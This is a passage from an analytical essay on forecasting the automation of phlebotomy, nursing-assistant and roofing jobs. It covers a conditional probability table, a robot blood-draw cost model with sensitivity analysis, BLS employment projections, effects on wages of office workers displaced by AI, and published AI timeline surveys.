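| All four | 0.005 | 0.189 |

Weighting the two columns by their likelihood gives 0.75 × 0.005 + 0.25 × 0.189, or about 5 percent. Almost all of this 5 percent comes from the fast column. If fast progress were as likely as slow, the total would nearly double, to about 10 percent.

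If we had used one column, averaging each row over the two cases and then multiplying the averages, we would have got 1.7 percent, a third of the correct figure. That calculation is wrong because the conditions are related. Better robots would be more capable, safer and cheaper at the same time, so success on one condition makes success on the others more likely. Anyone who splits a forecast into steps should check for this error, because multiplying enough cautious guesses together makes almost any event look impossible.

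The table doesn't include the nursing assistants' exposure score. If that score doubled because more people asked chatbots for help with charting, these probabilities would stay the same.

### What a robot blood draw costs

For phlebotomy, the FDA's authorization of Aletta has already settled much of the doubt about capability, reliability and law, at least for adult outpatients. Cost is the next obstacle, and we can estimate it with simple arithmetic:

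cost per robot draw = (yearly machine cost + service + supervision) ÷ draws per year

The median phlebotomist earned $21.75 an hour in May 2025, according to BLS. The ratio of three machines to one supervisor is the maximum under the device's plans. The other inputs, including the machine's price, are assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Phlebotomist's hourly pay | $21.75 | BLS median |
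| Hourly cost with benefits and payroll taxes | $30.45 | Assumed 40% on top of pay |
| Staff time per patient, drawing by hand | 5 minutes | Assumed |
| Machine | $40,000 a year | Assumed price of $200,000 over five years, without interest |
| Service | $20,000 a year | Assumed |
| Supervision | $20,300 a year | A third of one phlebotomist's 2,000 hours |
| Draws per machine | 12,500 a year | Assumed 50 a day for 250 days |

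The robot costs $80,300 a year, or $6.42 per draw. Drawing blood by hand takes five minutes of a phlebotomist's time, which costs $2.54. To break even at this volume, the machine and its service together would have to cost about $11,400 a year instead of $60,000.

The next table varies one input at a time, from a value that favors the robot to one that favors manual draws. With the original inputs, a robot draw costs $3.89 more than a manual one.

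| Input changed | Range | Extra cost of a robot draw |
|---|---|---|
| Draws per machine per day | 100 to 25 | $1.49 to $10.31 |
| Price of the machine | $100,000 to $300,000 | $2.29 to $5.49 |
| Machines per supervisor | 6 to 2 | $3.07 to $4.70 |
| Yearly service | $10,000 to $30,000 | $3.09 to $4.69 |
| Staff time per manual draw | 7 to 4 minutes | $2.87 to $4.39 |
| Phlebotomist's hourly pay | $30 to $18 | $3.54 to $4.04 |

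The number of draws matters most, so a busy hospital laboratory could have a reason to buy a robot years before a small clinic does. At 100 draws a day, the calculation includes twice as much supervision, because one person couldn't identify 300 patients and label their samples.

Pay matters least, although people often expect higher wages to lead to automation. A phlebotomist still supervises the robot, so a raise increases the cost of drawing blood both by hand and by robot. Raising pay from $21.75 to $30 an hour narrows the gap between those costs by only 35 cents.

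The robot becomes cheaper than the phlebotomist when three of the changes in the table are combined. With 100 draws a day, a $100,000 machine and seven minutes for a manual draw, each draw costs $3.22 by robot and $3.55 by phlebotomist. No single change in the table is enough to make the robot cheaper.

The calculation leaves out the patients that the robot passes back to a phlebotomist, which makes the robot look better than it is. It also leaves out any savings from fewer repeat draws or needle injuries to staff. A center that can't fill a vacancy should compare the robot's cost with the income from the tests it is turning away, which could be far more than $2.54 a patient.

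### What BLS projects for 2025 to 2035

A forecast of jobs has to estimate how the amount of work will change, as well as what machines will do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) is a reasonable starting point for estimating the amount of work. It projects that total US employment will grow by 3.5 percent from 2025 to 2035, down from 10.9 percent in the previous decade.

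| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected change to 2035 | Median pay, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phlebotomists | 143,900 | +7% | $21.75 an hour |
| Nursing assistants | 1,505,900 | +3% | $42,260 a year |
| Roofers | about 167,000 (2024) | "Faster than average" | $55,440 a year |

The roofers' growth category comes from O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry*, which republishes the BLS projections, and their pay figure comes from a BLS overview of construction jobs. Median pay for all US workers was $50,980. Roofers earn somewhat more than that, and nursing assistants earn much less.

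An aging population and widespread chronic disease raise demand for both care and blood tests, but the number of nursing assistant jobs is projected to grow only about as fast as the average for all occupations. BLS explains that financial pressure may lead some nursing homes to close or cut staff, while more care moves into people's homes. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) puts the projected gain for home health and personal care aides at 847,300 jobs, more than twenty times the 39,000 for nursing assistants. Those aides do similar work for less money, a median of $35,800.

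Job growth is also a poor guide to how easy it will be to get hired. BLS expects about 203,300 openings a year for nursing assistants and orderlies combined, and about 98 percent of them come from people leaving the job. Roofing has about 12,000 openings a year.

Jobs with low exposure scores aren't consistently projected to grow. Pile driver operators have an AI applicability score of zero, yet O*NET OnLine lists them as declining, along with stonemasons, carpet installers and carpenters' helpers. Projections for highly exposed jobs are also mixed. Vasilauskas and Horrigan combined their own exposure measure with the BLS projections for 2023 to 2033. The Upjohn Institute's summary of their results, *AI exposure and the future of work*, reports that many highly exposed professional jobs, such as accounting and engineering, were projected to grow, while exposed clerical jobs were projected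 to shrink.

A forecaster can start from the BLS projection and adjust it for the effect of a new machine. BLS projects that phlebotomists' jobs will grow by 7 percent. Suppose demand for blood draws grows by the same amount, and that by 2035 robots do a fifth of all draws and save a quarter of the staff time on each. The average staff time per draw then falls by 5 percent, and employment rises by about 1.7 percent (1.07 × 0.95 ≈ 1.017) instead of 7 percent.

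### Why the projections can't confirm that a job is safe

BLS assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace. Its economists reason, sensibly, that employers usually take a long time to work out how to use a new technology. But the projection can't show whether robots will break with the historical pace, because it assumes they won't. BLS warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than before.

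BLS adjusts its figures for particular technologies when it finds convincing evidence. According to another BLS page, a new technology can enter the projections by reducing the number of workers an industry needs for the same output or by changing its mix of workers. The 2026 projections include some physical automation, with automated machinery reducing the need for factory workers.

BLS picks the occupations it studies partly by their AI exposure. Its factsheet *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* reports that most of the resulting changes were in computing, the arts and media, business and office work, and legal services. The kinds of AI it names are language models, image and video generation, and AI agents. An occupation with a low exposure score is therefore less likely to be studied closely, and without close study its projection mostly continues past trends.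 This means steady projected growth for roofers is not fully independent evidence that their low exposure score is right, because the projection may depend partly on that low exposure.

BLS also assumes full employment in 2035. It projects the size of the labor force and then distributes roughly that many jobs, so the method can't show AI causing mass unemployment. An equal rise in productivity across industries, even a large one, would leave its employment figures unchanged. The projections are useful for comparing occupations under ordinary conditions, but their record on these jobs is mixed, as the 2013 overestimate for nursing assistants showed.

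### Office workers who need new jobs

AI can affect roofers and nursing assistants without changing any of their tasks, because people who lose office jobs may compete for theirs. The effect would be largest in occupations that are easy to enter, such as these two.

The effect would be small if the BLS projections are right. They show office and administrative jobs falling by 752,100 over the decade. If a tenth of that number looked for work as nursing assistants or orderlies, about 7,500 extra people a year would compete for 203,300 annual openings. If AI instead eliminated a fifth of office and administrative jobs in five years, the loss would be five times as large in half the time. A tenth of that number would be about 75,000 people a year, equal to more than a third of the openings.

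This could lower pay even while employment grows. Suppose demand for nursing assistants rises by 3 percent, and the number of people willing to do the job at the current wage rises by 5 percent. Suppose also that a 1 percent fall in pay raises the number of workers employers want by 0.5 percent and lowers the number of people who want the job by 1 percent. Pay then changes by (3 − 5)/(0.5 + 1), a fall of about 1.3 percent, while employment rises by about 3.7 percent. A forecaster who looked only at the number of jobs would miss the fall in pay.

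The best historical evidence on pay is more encouraging. In *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013), David Autor and David Dorn compared US local labor markets from 1980 to 2005. Places that started with more routine work adopted computers faster, and more of their less educated workers moved into service jobs such as caring, cleaning and preparing food. Pay in service jobs rose over the period, partly because customers had no close substitute for in-person help.

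That could happen again, but the people who lose office jobs to AI may be different. Many will have degrees and have earned more than nursing assistants do, so they may first try for better-paid work, such as nursing or the electrical trades. Some will rule out roofing because of the heights or the heat.

### Changes in what people buy

AI can also change how much care and construction people pay for. BLS expects data centers and other AI infrastructure to raise demand for electricity, and it projects that employment of solar panel installers will grow 36.5 percent. But it projects fewer than 15,000 new jobs for solar installers and wind turbine technicians combined, and most roofers' work still depends more on aging roofs and hail damage than on new data centers.

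A loss of office income would have the opposite effect. A household can postpone a new roof for a year or two if the old one isn't leaking. Roofing employment was still low in 2012 after the housing crash, which shows how much the trade depends on customers' finances. Nursing care is harder to postpone, but public programs pay for much of it, so nursing homes' budgets depend on tax revenue and what politicians decide to spend.

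Growing demand can also outweigh productivity gains from AI. In its earlier projections for 2024 to 2034, BLS expected AI tools to make medical secretaries more productive at billing and claims, but it still projected 4.2 percent growth in their employment because demand for health care was rising strongly. It projected a 4.9 percent decline for medical transcriptionists, whose main task can be done by speech recognition.

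### When employers can't find workers

Labor shortages often raise workers' pay, but they also give employers a reason to automate. Axios notes that other reports have linked slower US job growth partly to the steep fall in immigration over the past year. Construction and care both employ many immigrants, so some employers there may struggle to hire even if office workers elsewhere are losing their jobs.

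Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in *Demographics and Automation* (2022) that countries that aged faster adopted more industrial robots, because they were short of the middle-aged workers who do most manual production work. But nursing homes mostly can't buy robots that already work well, as factories could.

For example, at the end of 1964, the United States ended an agreement that had brought in nearly half a million seasonal farm workers from Mexico. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018), Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found that farm wages rose no faster in the states that had relied on these workers than in other states. Tomato growers switched to a harvesting machine that already existed. Growers of crops without a suitable machine, such as asparagus, produced less.

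Outpatient blood collection is now more like the tomato case, because a hospital short of phlebotomists will soon have a machine to consider. Nursing homes, like the asparagus growers, still have no such option. If they can't hire enough assistants in the next few years, residents will probably get less care, or relatives will provide it.

### Could AI speed up the robots?

The argument for expecting little automation of hands-on work depends on physical technology continuing to improve at about its present pace. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could speed up that improvement. They work at Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, and describe the piece as a rough research note.

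Their argument starts with AI that can do people's cognitive work, including engineering and management. At first, such AI would raise physical output by directing human workers. Later, robots would replace the workers, and automated factories would build more and better robots, which would build more factories. Each round would take less time than the one before. In the last stage, tiny machines would assemble products at the smallest scales, and total physical labor might double in days. Davidson discusses the limits on this growth in more detail with the philosopher Will MacAskill in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, which covers the case for weekly doubling and the point at which natural resources would run short.

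Even on this view, physical work changes later than office work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, while AI algorithms do so every year or less. Better robots also have to be built before they can be used, whereas a better AI model can start work on its successor immediately.

A doubling time of one to four years is a very wide range for a five-year forecast. Robots become 32 times as efficient in five years if their efficiency doubles every year, but only about 2.4 times as efficient if it doubles every four years. If we assume, generously, that each doubling halves the yearly cost of a blood-drawing robot and its service, the slow rate lowers the cost of a draw from $6.42 to $3.64, still more than the phlebotomist's $2.54. The fast rate lowers it to $1.77, nearly all of it for supervision. Whether the robot pays for itself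 therefore depends on where the doubling time falls within the range that Davidson and Hadshar consider plausible.

Manufacturing may be less of an obstacle than it seems. If makers of humanoid robots keep up their third-quarter pace, they will ship about 54,000 in 2026. If shipments then double every year, much slower than their growth since 2024, they will reach about 1.7 million in 2031, more than the number of US nursing assistants. Most would go to warehouses and factories, but there would still be enough for nursing homes to buy if the robots worked.

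The stronger argument for slow deployment is that much remains to be done after a robot works in a laboratory. Even if AI designs the robot quickly, a trial has to follow frail residents long enough to count falls and bedsores. Regulators have to decide what they will accept, and nursing homes with little money have to pay for the robot and retrain staff. Aletta's slow start in Europe suggests how long this can take.

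AI could shorten some of this, for example by simulating more of the testing or preparing the documents for a regulator, but it can't make three months of observation take a week. The industrial explosion argument, like the example of turning a resident, is therefore a good reason to give fast progress a substantial probability in a forecast for 2031. It is a much better reason to distrust any confident forecast for 2040.

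The stage in which AI directs human workers could be good for people in hands-on jobs. If planning and design became very cheap, production would be limited by the number of people who could carry out the plans, and employers might bid up their pay. The gain would be smaller if an AI giving instructions through a headset could make almost anyone a passable roofer.

### Forecasts that include physical work

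Many of the best-known AI forecasts leave out physical work. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports forecasts of when AI will outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. Neither date applies to nursing assistants or roofers, because the question excludes mainly physical jobs.

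*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, includes physical work in its forecasts. It surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answers gave an even chance by 2047. It asked others when all occupations would be fully automatable, and their combined answers gave an even chance by 2116.

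The two questions are nearly equivalent, because a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The 69-year gap between the answers suggests that the researchers had no settled view and that their dates depended largely on the wording. Both questions were also about what would be feasible, and respondents were told to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The answers are three years old, and AI has advanced very quickly since then.

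Roboticists' forecasts are more specific but differ just as much, as Jie Tan's and Rodney Brooks's did. Tan's forecast of robots in daily life could come true if robots fold towels but never lift a patient. It would be more useful to ask a panel of forecasters about a specific task, place, level of use and year, such as whether robots will do at least 10 percent of outpatient blood draws in the United States in 2031.
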